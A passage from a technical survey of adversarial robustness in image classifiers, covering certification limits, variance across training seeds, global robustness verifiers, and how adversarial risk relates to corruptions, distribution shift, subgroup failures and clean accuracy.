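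Even if the verifier certified all 10,000 images, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the share of inputs without a certificate. Under the 0–1 loss, a single error among those inputs would make the worst-case risk 1.

Recording the size of the losses doesn't give a bound on the loss at other inputs either. Suppose the tester also records an upper bound on the loss in each neighbourhood, and the highest of the 10,000 bounds is 0.5. A new input from D is as likely as any of the others to have the highest bound of all 10,001, so its bound exceeds 0.5 with probability at most 1 in 10,001. But this argument doesn't limit how far the new bound can exceed 0.5. It could be 0.6 or 1,000.

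### One training run does not stand for another

A population rate is also specific to one trained network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) examined how much the rate changes when a developer repeats the training with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. They trained ten more to detect frost in photographs of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, after shrinking the photographs to the size of MNIST digits. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. To test whether seeds that yield more certificates on some images also yield more on others, they correlated the number of certificates on the first 50 images with the number on the last 50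 across the ten seeds.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 0.416 |
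| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.733 |

(The paper's discussion of related work gives correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%. The lowest values in its results table are 96.6% and 31.1%.)

The standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.057 points for MNIST and 0.198 points for Mars frost. Part of this contrast arises because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% or 84% test accuracy, which left the accuracies little room to differ.

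The MNIST networks differ from seed to seed by more than the choice of images can explain. With 100 images and an average of 54.3%, randomness in that choice would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, compared with the observed 28.9. The high correlations also suggest that the networks themselves differ. On MNIST, then, certificates on some images predict the same network's performance on other images well, but they don't reliably predict the performance of another network trained with the same recipe.

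For Mars frost, much of the variation between the networks may be noise. At a radius of 0.0006, ten networks with identical population rates could show a standard deviation of up to about 4.9 points on 100 images, and the observed standard deviation is 5.9. If the true rates hardly differ, the correlation between halves should be low. The observed correlation of 0.311 is also very uncertain because it comes from ten networks, with a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. Le and Cao are right that picking the best seed after verification may not give a better network for new images, but the experiment is too small to show how often it would fail.

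The choice of radius also makes the variation between seeds look large. Increasing the radius from 0.006 to 0.007 lowers the average MNIST result by 27 points, and increasing it to 0.008 lowers the result by another 32. The standard deviation of 28.9 points at 0.007 therefore corresponds to a difference between seeds of roughly 0.001 in the radius at which the verifier starts to fail. Some of the variation may also come from how easily the verifier handles each network, since an image that needs more than five minutes counts as uncertified even if the network is robust on it.

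Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points. They conclude that such results are unconvincing. However, their networks had ordinary training, and developers who want certificates normally use certified training, whose results may vary less. The advice to report uncertainty is sound even if the figure of 28.9 doesn't apply to certified training, because the smaller variation between MTL-IBP's training runs is still enough to obscure the half-point differences between some certified methods.

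### Covering the input space

A tester could avoid statistics altogether by certifying enough points for their neighbourhoods to cover every possible input. For CIFAR-10, the input domain is a cube with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is itself a cube, with sides of 16/255. Sixteen intervals of that length cover the range of one coordinate, so a grid of

$$16^{3{,}072}\ \approx\ 10^{3{,}699}$$

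balls covers the domain.

No arrangement can use fewer balls. There are 16 to the power of 3,072 images whose colour values, as whole numbers from 0 to 255, are all multiples of 17, because each coordinate has 16 such values to choose from. Any two of these images differ by at least 17 steps in some coordinate, but two images in the same ball can differ by at most 16 in any coordinate, so each of these images needs a separate ball.

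A larger radius doesn't make it practical to cover the input space with tested points. At 64/255, two intervals cover each coordinate, but the full space still takes 2 to the power of 3,072 points, or about 10⁹²⁵. Labels would also no longer stay constant within that radius.

Nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like static, so covering it is more than anyone needs. The images that matter may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, the manifold that Stutz and colleagues studied. The number of dimensions of this surface is called the intrinsic dimension, and Pope and others estimated in 2021 that it is much lower than the number of pixels for common image datasets. If the surface were a flat cube with k dimensions, as wide as the full brightness range and lined up with the coordinates, covering it would take 16ᵏ balls:

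| Dimensions k | Balls of radius 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹² |
| 20 | about 10²⁴ |
| 30 | about 10³⁶ |

Melis and colleagues needed about ten hours to process 10,000 test images at 8/255, an average of 3.6 seconds per image. At that speed, even the 10¹² certificates in the first row would take more than 100,000 years.

The counts in the table are also optimistic because a real surface is curved and can be very long in ℓ∞ distance. Shifting an image with a sharp edge by one pixel moves it by 1, the full width of the cube, so a path through all positions of one object may need many more than 16 balls. Estimates of intrinsic dimension come from distances between sampled images, so they give little information about parts of the support that the sample misses. Nobody knows exactly where the surface lies, so a tester would not know where to put the balls.

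Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from every MNIST test image to the closest other image. The smallest distance was 0.33, and most were much larger. At the usual radius of 0.1, or even at 0.3, no test image lies in the neighbourhood of another, so certifying 9,999 of the images would prove nothing about the last one.

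A verifier can save work by proving several neighbourhoods at once, but this doesn't certify the inputs between them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that merging neighbourhoods at the input makes most proofs fail, because the merged region contains too many images that belong to none of them. Their verifier follows each neighbourhood separately through the early layers, then merges small groups at a later layer, where inputs of the same class have more similar internal values. This made verification 2.3 times faster on average and up to 4.1 times faster at best. They state that certifying a test set gives no guarantee for unseen neighbourhoods, but defend the practice as a way to compare networks.

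### Certifying each input when it arrives

If certificates can't cover future inputs in advance, a system can run the verifier on every input it receives. This avoids extrapolation, but the correct label is unknown. During testing, a certificate counts towards certified accuracy only if the prediction matches a known label. In use, the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, and wrong predictions can be just as stable as correct ones.

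Cullen and colleagues state this as a theorem: a certificate of a given size may belong to the correct class or to an incorrect one, so its existence alone doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input. Whatever image arrives, it returns the same class with probability 0.75. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every image a certified radius of

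$$0.5\cdot\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\ \approx\ 0.34.$$

With ten equally common classes, nine in ten of these certificates are for wrong predictions. Le and Cao's definition of robustness also requires only that the prediction stay constant, not that it be correct. Their frost detectors had about 84% accuracy, so some of the certificates they counted may also be for wrong predictions.

An attacker can move an input to a point with a larger certified radius. In the toy network with two ReLU units, the positive input (0.6, 0) has a safe radius of 0.1. If an attacker moves it by 0.4 to (0.2, 0), the network predicts the negative class. Within a distance r of that point, the positive score is at most 0.4 + 2r, which stays below the negative score of 1 for any r under 0.3. The attacked input therefore has a certified radius of 0.3, three times the original's. Cullen and colleagues note that adversarial examples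 may tend to get smaller certificates because they lie near a boundary, but warn that this is only a rule of thumb.

A certificate is much more informative if the attacker has a known limit. Let x be the original input and x′ the one that arrives, at most ε away. Suppose the verifier certifies x′ at radius ε. Then x lies inside the certified neighbourhood, so

$$f(x')=f(x).$$

If there was an attack, it did not change the prediction. If the network classified x correctly and x′ has the same true label, the prediction for x′ is also correct. In the toy example, the certificate at (0.2, 0) is smaller than 0.4, so a system designed for changes of up to 0.4 would not rely on it.

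Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against such a bounded attacker, and add that it still doesn't make the original prediction correct. It does give a useful limit on errors. If a system rejects every input without a certificate at radius ε, it can accept a wrong prediction only when the network was already wrong on the original. Hence

$$\Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}]\ \le\ R(f)$$

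under the 0–1 loss, whatever the bounded attacker does. For the student network at 2/255, with 79.21% ordinary accuracy, this limit is about 20.8%. Without rejection, the certificates only guarantee an error rate below about 34.9% on the test set. The price is that the attacker can push inputs towards a boundary and cause many rejections, so the system needs some other way to handle them.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a guarantee doesn't always improve security, because people may read "certified" as "secure" and neglect other protections. They also warn that an attacker who sees the certificates can use them to skip regions where searching for an error would be futile. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. These objections concern how people use certificates. The guarantee itself still holds against an attacker who stays within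 ε, though it doesn't cover one who can exceed it.

### Why a useful classifier cannot be robust everywhere

Testing points one by one would be unnecessary if a proof covered the whole domain. The obvious property to ask for is that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class:

$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ f(x)=f(x')\qquad\text{for all }x,x'\text{ in the domain}.$$

On a connected domain such as the pixel cube, only a constant classifier has this property. The proof is short:

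1. Take any two inputs a and b, and draw the straight line between them. The line stays inside the cube.
2. Divide the line into equal steps, each no longer than ε.
3. The two ends of each step are within ε of each other, so they get the same class.
4. Following the steps from a to b gives f(a) = f(b). Since a and b were arbitrary, every input gets the same class.

Any two CIFAR-10-sized images are at most 32 steps apart when each step can be as large as 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a frog and one of a ship must change its prediction in at least one of the steps between them.

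If every input in a connected domain has a neighbourhood, however small, with a constant class, then all inputs have the same class, even if the radius varies from input to input. This is because the set of inputs in each class is open, meaning that it contains a small region around each of its members. A connected domain can't be divided into two or more non-empty open sets that don't overlap.

The argument depends on the images between the frog and the ship. If the domain were only the support of D, and its classes were more than ε apart, no chain of short steps would connect the classes, and a classifier could be robust everywhere on the domain. Yang and colleagues found such gaps between classes in the samples they examined. But verification requires an exact description of the domain, and nobody has one for the support of D.

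### Leaving a gap between the classes

A classifier can avoid the contradiction by declining to answer near its boundaries, as Leino and others proposed in 2021. Cullen and colleagues describe the method as adding an output, ⊥, for abstaining and requiring that the network never assign different classes to two inputs within ε of each other. It may assign ⊥ to one or both. The regions of any two classes are then more than ε apart.

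Any sound certifier can produce such a classifier. Let F(x) be the network's prediction if the certifier proves that it is constant within ε of x, and ⊥ (abstain) otherwise. If F returns a class for two inputs within ε of each other, the second lies in the certified neighbourhood of the first, so both get the same class. A system that rejects uncertified inputs on arrival, as in the bounded-attacker case, is therefore already globally robust. In the toy network with ε = 0.1, F abstains on the line x₂ = 0 only where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

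Leino and others use a Lipschitz bound L, so the network needs to abstain only when its highest class score exceeds the second highest by Lε or less. If L is loose, the network abstains more often than necessary.

The other repair uses the network's own confidence. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) compare two versions:

- The asymmetric property requires that if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ, every input within ε gets the same class as x.
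- The symmetric property forbids only pairs of inputs within ε that get different classes when both confidences are above τ.

Athavale and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that has one input coordinate x and two classes with scores x and 0. The network predicts the first class when x is positive, and its confidence exceeds 75% when x is more than ln 3, or about 1.10, from zero. For ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75, the symmetric property holds because confident inputs from different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The asymmetric property fails because the confident input 1.1 is within 1.5 of −0.4, which the network assigns to the other class with about 60% confidence. They argue that this failure is acceptable if a person reviews all predictions below the threshold.

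A confidence threshold works for much the same reason as abstention. A confidence above τ implies a lead of more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)) over every other class. If Lε is at most ln(τ/(1 − τ)), every input within ε gets the same prediction. The toy network has L = 2 in the ℓ2 distance, so for ε = 0.1 the lead must exceed 0.2, which a threshold of 0.55 guarantees. This proves the asymmetric property for the entire plane without testing any inputs.

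Large networks with ordinary training would probably fail both versions of the property. Goodfellow and colleagues' network classified an altered image of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, so a high confidence threshold would not have excluded that image. If the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the property holds but guarantees nothing.

These repairs also do not bound the worst-case loss. A constant classifier satisfies all of them. The classifier with the isolated cluster can satisfy them too, if it is confidently wrong on the cluster and abstains or loses confidence around it. Global robustness rules out sudden changes between confident answers, but a classifier can still be confidently wrong over a large region.

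### How far global verifiers have come

Global verification is harder than local verification because both inputs can vary. If a verifier bounds the network's outputs for x and x′ separately and then subtracts, it loses the information that the inputs were close. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with the toy network's two ReLU units, for inputs between 0 and 1. The value entering the second unit, x₁ − x₂, ranges from −1 to 1. Even when the two inputs are identical, subtracting the separate approximations of that unit's output allows a difference of up to 1 in either direction. Their program, TwoSafe, also tracks the difference between the two calculations through every layer, and correctly finds that the outputs differ by 0.

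When a proof fails, TwoSafe divides the input space into smaller regions that overlap slightly. Without the overlap, it would miss pairs with one input on each side of a cut. The table shows the lowest thresholds for which it proved each property within two hours. The inputs are scaled to between −1 and 1, or between −0.5 and 0.5 for the particle network, and ε is 0.001.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU units | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
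|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success in the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classify particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avoid aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognise human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The earlier verifier that Athavale and colleagues compare with had handled networks of only up to 15 ReLU units. For the activity network, the problem quickly gets harder as ε grows. At ε = 0.001, every proof took less than 13 seconds. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property only for thresholds of 0.9 and above, and found a real counterexample at a threshold of 0.6.

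The result for the aircraft network is weaker than the others. It covers only a small part of the input space, and the researchers found no input there that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply to any input. They did find such inputs for the other three networks.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, verify a different property on larger networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons. It requires that a chosen output change by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. A non-constant classifier can satisfy this because its scores can change gradually while the predicted class switches, so the property doesn't guarantee that nearby inputs get the same class.

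Their program, SABRE, first runs an existing approximate verifier and, if that fails, splits the problem into cases. It splits on whether the value entering a unit is larger for the first input or for the second, rather than on whether the unit is active. The approximate verifier solved 115 of 817 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving about 61% unsolved. On CIFAR-10, the two programs together solved 33 of 158.

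The image results are called global, but for MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fukuda and colleagues limit both inputs to a box around one starting image. The box has a radius of at most 12/256, about one and a half times the usual CIFAR-10 neighbourhood. Like a local certificate, a proof for one box does not cover the rest of the image space.

### Estimating global robustness from samples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define the domain with a program that generates inputs, to avoid the meaningless parts of the pixel cube. Their program draws handwritten characters in 50 classes from a model of pen strokes. It can produce as many new characters as the tester wants, so the results don't depend on a fixed test set.

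For each generated character, they estimate the share of its neighbourhood on which the prediction differs from the one for the character itself. They count the character as robust if this share is at most a tolerance t. Since t can be as low as 10⁻¹⁵, ordinary random sampling is useless, and they use a method called multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 200 random points in the neighbourhood and calculate how close each comes to changing the prediction.
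2. Keep the closest tenth.
3. Make small random moves from those points to get 200 new ones that are all at least as close to a change as the cut-off.
4. Repeat until enough points have a changed prediction.

Each round makes the event ten times rarer, so the estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, times the final share of points whose prediction changed. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 15 rounds. Because this is slow, Li and colleagues ran it on only 60 of 800 characters. For the other 740, they predicted the result from the average and spread of the margin under random changes, using a line fitted to the 60.

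| Tolerated share of the neighbourhood, t | Characters counted as robust |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

The whole estimate took just under two hours on a desktop computer. In about the same time, ordinary sampling tested 25 characters with 100,000 points each and could not give an estimate for the two lower tolerances.

With 800 independent characters, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of about 4.8 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if every local estimate is exact. The local estimates add further error, because the fitted line assumes that margins under random noise are roughly normally distributed. Li and colleagues found that this works better for small radii. The result also applies only to characters from the generator, which may leave out some styles of real handwriting.

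The tolerance matters most for security. A character with errors in 10⁻¹⁵ of its neighbourhood counts as robust at every tolerance in the table, but an attacker who knows the weights may still find those errors easily, as in the earlier linear example. Li and colleagues justify the tolerance by noting that defences such as randomised smoothing can outvote rare errors, but smoothing protects only the smoothed classifier. The share of robust characters was still falling at the lowest tolerance in the table, so the 73.5% figure can't be used to estimate how many characters have no errors nearby.

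## Whether lower adversarial risk goes with fewer failures elsewhere

Attacks and certificates cover only the neighbourhoods someone has chosen to examine. Low adversarial risk could still be a useful sign if classifiers that have it also tend to fail less on other inputs. Some researchers have checked this by comparing many finished classifiers and looking for a correlation. Others have trained one architecture with and without an attack, which shows the effect of adversarial training. The two methods can produce different results because finished classifiers also differ in size, training data and other respects.

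### Attacks that the training did not include

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduces an ImageNet benchmark of eight attacks that don't limit the ℓp distance between the original and attacked images. One adds snowflakes, another warps the image, and another splits it into bands and shifts their colours. PGD searches over each attack's parameters, such as the brightness of every snowflake, within a fixed limit. A network's score, called UA2, is its average accuracy under the eight attacks. Human labellers chose the right class for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the originals, so the original labels mostly remain valid.

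| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ∞ 4/255 | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 changes of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
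| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The three ResNet-50 rows show that adversarial training helped against attacks not used in training, but unevenly. Training against ℓ∞ changes raised accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% under the snow attack, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% under an attack that covers the image with patterned noise.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline. Its whole advantage comes from one attack, which alters the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use. Under that attack, the ℓ2-trained network had 39.7% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for the ℓ∞-trained network. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ2-trained network averaged 10.2% and the ℓ∞-trained network 10.4%.

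The relation is looser across different networks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that UA2 rises with ℓp robustness among adversarially trained networks. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, which PGD fools on every image, has nearly twice the UA2 of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, though it is also larger, newer and trained on more data. DINOv2, trained mostly on a huge collection of unlabelled images, has the highest UA2. That score may be too high, because the eight attacks behind UA2 rely on PGD, and stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 15.3% under PGD to 0.0%.

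In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, under the attack each had trained against and under six others. For each pair of scores, they calculated R², the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. R² was above 0.7 whenever the new attack used a larger radius or a different ℓp distance. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, R² was close to 0 when the new attack warped the image or was limited by an estimate of how different the original and altered images look to people.

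Rankings can therefore change a lot. The best network in the CIFAR-10 ranking had 70.7% accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack and averaged 35.8% under the six new ones. Another network had 53.8% accuracy under the usual attack but averaged 46.2% under the new ones. It rose from 70th place to 3rd when the ranking included performance under changed conditions.

A developer can also train against a broader set of changes. One ResNet-50 trained against an attack that limits perceived difference had 28.6% accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack, compared with 49.4% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18. Under the four new attacks that don't use an ℓp distance, the ResNet-50 did better, with 48.4% accuracy compared with 19.1%. But two of those four attacks limit perceived difference much as its training did, so they were not really unforeseen for that network.

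### Random noise

For random noise, there is a mathematical reason to expect a connection. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the flat boundary that also explains the radius in randomised smoothing. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes a linear classifier err at a rate μ, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of

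$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 from the original (0.1 times the square root of 3,072), so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images came close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, and its nearest errors were further away than the formula predicts. (PGD may miss closer errors, so the true distances could be smaller.)

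Adversarial training and training on noisy images each increased, on average, both the noise level that a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the tolerable noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. In this comparison, at least, lower adversarial risk went with fewer failures on other inputs.

A second result, which holds for any shape of decision boundary, implies that low adversarial risk on noisy images requires almost perfect accuracy on them. If a classifier's error rate μ on noisy copies of an image is below one half, then at least half of those copies are within an ℓ2 distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. At σ = 0.1, for example, most copies can be free of errors within a distance of 0.5 only if μ is below Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million.

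Low adversarial risk on clean images doesn't guarantee low error on noisy ones. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within 0.5 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. The image contributes nothing to the adversarial risk at a radius of 0.5, yet the classifier mislabels nearly all of its noisy copies at σ = 0.1, because they lie about 5.5 away. Ford and colleagues provide evidence that real networks seldom behave like this.

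### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog, snow and changes in contrast. Its usual score is the mean corruption error, a scaled average of error rates, so lower is better. Kaufmann and colleagues compared this score with results from their own eight attacks on ResNet-50 networks. They also ran the attacks with random settings instead of searching for them.

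| Training | Mean corruption error | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, searched settings (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| On randomly edited images (AugMix) | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Against ℓ2 changes of 5 | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Adversarial training made these networks more accurate on inputs an attacker searches for, but less accurate on randomly corrupted ones. Much of the loss may come from their lower accuracy on clean photographs, which fell by at least 20 points, since a network that misclassifies more clean photographs will normally misclassify more foggy ones. Whatever the reason, AugMix is the better choice for a user who expects bad weather and no attackers.

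The kind of corruption also matters. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy under attack falls when the attack starts from a corrupted image instead of a clean one. The average fall was between 8 and 12 percentage points for the three kinds of noise, 30 for fog and 32 for contrast. Fog and contrast shift many pixels together, so the argument from independent noise doesn't apply to them. On ImageNet, ten extra points of accuracy under attack on clean images went with only about one extra point on foggy ones.

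Averages over many networks can hide exceptions. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with a method called HAT, had low adversarial risk for its time, with 60.9% accuracy under attack on clean images. But it lost 46 points when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

### New data from other sources

Corruptions are artificial, but classifiers are also used on photographs from new places, cameras and viewpoints. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Training on more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. The paper also argued that comparisons should control for accuracy on unshifted data, because classifiers that are more accurate there tend to do better on new data too.

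Li and colleagues later tested a narrower claim, that low adversarial risk on the original data predicts low adversarial risk on changed data. Their changed data combined the 15 corruptions with four natural variants of each dataset. The two risks were strongly correlated for most changes, with R² above 0.9. The correlation was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and some of the natural variants, and it weakened further when they left out the worst networks. It is therefore less useful to a developer choosing among good networks.

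Even where networks keep their ranking on changed data, their accuracy under attack falls. The average drop was 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks and 27 for ImageNet networks, both trained against ℓ∞ changes. Li and colleagues observe that the most robust networks lost the most points, and they speak of diminishing returns. But the best CIFAR-10 network in their main table kept a larger share of its accuracy than the last one did. It went from 70.7% to 44.4%, which is 63% of its original figure, while the last one went from 43.3% to 25.3%, or 58%.

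They also extended the fitted lines to an imaginary network with 100% accuracy under attack on the original data. Its accuracy under attack on changed data would be 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. No existing network is close to 100% on the original data, so these figures are guesses that assume present trends will continue.

The original question covered all failures, including ordinary errors with no attacker involved. Li and colleagues found no evident relation on CIFAR-10 between accuracy under attack on the original images and accuracy without an attack on changed images, and only a weak relation on ImageNet. The table compares two strong adversarially trained networks with two designed for corrupted images.

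| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy, changed data | Accuracy under attack, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 93.2% | 70.7% | 76.0% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with PGD | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-18, designed for corruptions (PLAT) | 94.7% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-18-2, designed for corruptions (CARD-Deck) | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.5% |

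Of the four networks, the two with almost no robustness to attack make the fewest ordinary errors on changed data. Between the two ResNet-18s, the one with an adversarial risk of nearly 1 scores almost 16 points higher on changed data, though it already led by 11 points on the original images. Corruptions also make up half of the changed-data score, which favours the networks built to handle them. Still, choosing the network with the lowest adversarial risk would not give the fewest ordinary errors on new photographs.

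### Classes and hidden subgroups

Adversarial risk is an average over inputs, so a low value can also conceal one kind of input on which the classifier fails. If a group makes up a share q of all inputs and has an adversarial risk of R_g, then

$$q\,R_g\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f).$$

With ten equally common classes, an adversarial risk of 0.3 doesn't exclude the possibility that every input of one class has an error nearby.

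Adversarial training appears to make such differences larger. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that it can cause serious disparity between classes, both in ordinary accuracy and in accuracy under attack, and proposes a training method to reduce it. A survey, *A.I. Robustness* (2022), cites a study that found these gaps specifically in adversarially trained networks. In that study, giving more weight to the weaker classes hurt overall performance. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several remedies and still judged the results unsatisfying. Testers can see these gaps by reporting adversarial risk separately for each class, which needs no new attacks or labels.

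Groups without labels are harder to find. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label, which covers solid and subsolid tumours, both central and peripheral. A classifier can do well on the label overall and badly on one of these types. The paper found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. It looked for these subsets by adding the missing labels, searching the classifier's mistakes for patterns, and grouping similar images with an algorithm.

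Hospitals often test classifiers separately by recorded attributes, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this can't reveal failures that depend on something unrecorded, such as subtle differences in how a machine took the image. Algorithms that group images can miss these failures too, because they usually rely on the network's internal values, and training pushes the network to discard such irrelevant differences. Images that share a hidden problem may therefore not be grouped together.

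When the groups are known, developers can train for the worst of them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) studies a method called group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any group:

$$R_{\text{group}}(f)=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,\big|\,g\big].$$

Two common tests are Waterbirds, which places land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear over water, so a network can do well on average by using the background. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.08% on Waterbirds and 95.33% on CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group was 70.65% and 44.89%. A method called JTT, which gives extra weight to difficult training examples, raised worst-group accuracy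 on CelebA to 79.71% but lowered average accuracy to 87.78%.

If the groups cover all inputs, worst-group risk lies between expected risk and worst-case risk, as adversarial risk does under the usual conditions. Worst-group risk and adversarial risk can still differ widely. A network that recognises water birds by the water behind them may have low adversarial risk, because a change of 8/255 is too small to turn a water background into a land one, and still fail on water birds over land. Conversely, the student network of Melis and colleagues with 0.52% accuracy under attack could have no weak group on unaltered images. For the classifier with the isolated cluster of errors, worst-group risk would be 1 if someone had defined the cluster as a group, but otherwise could be as low as the expected risk.

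The main difficulty is therefore knowing the groups, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that worst-group methods typically assume they are known. The makeup of a known group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the smaller Waterbirds groups, and worst-group accuracy fell for most of the methods it compared. Group DRO appeared to improve only because the original test data label three species of land bird as water birds. The worst group is often small, so a few wrong labels that would barely affect an average can distort its score.

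### The price in ordinary accuracy

Lower adversarial risk has often come with more errors on unaltered inputs. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 76.1% without adversarial training to 69.1%, 63.9% and 54.5% with training at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern in 18 ImageNet networks trained without attacks, where smaller changes to an image were enough to make the more accurate networks fail. According to its fitted curve, the change needed is about half as large at 80% accuracy as at 70%.

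Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy may be inherent, and prove that it exists in a simple setting. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) works through a similar example and stresses that unlimited data wouldn't remove the conflict.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1. The first coordinate of each input equals the label 90% of the time and is the opposite otherwise. Another 900 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1. Each of these alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

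An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.2 can turn every mean of 0.1 into −0.1 and every mean of −0.1 into 0.1. Classifying by the sum is then correct only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 90% accuracy with or without the attack, since a change of 0.2 can't flip the sign of 1 or −1.

No classifier can have both advantages:

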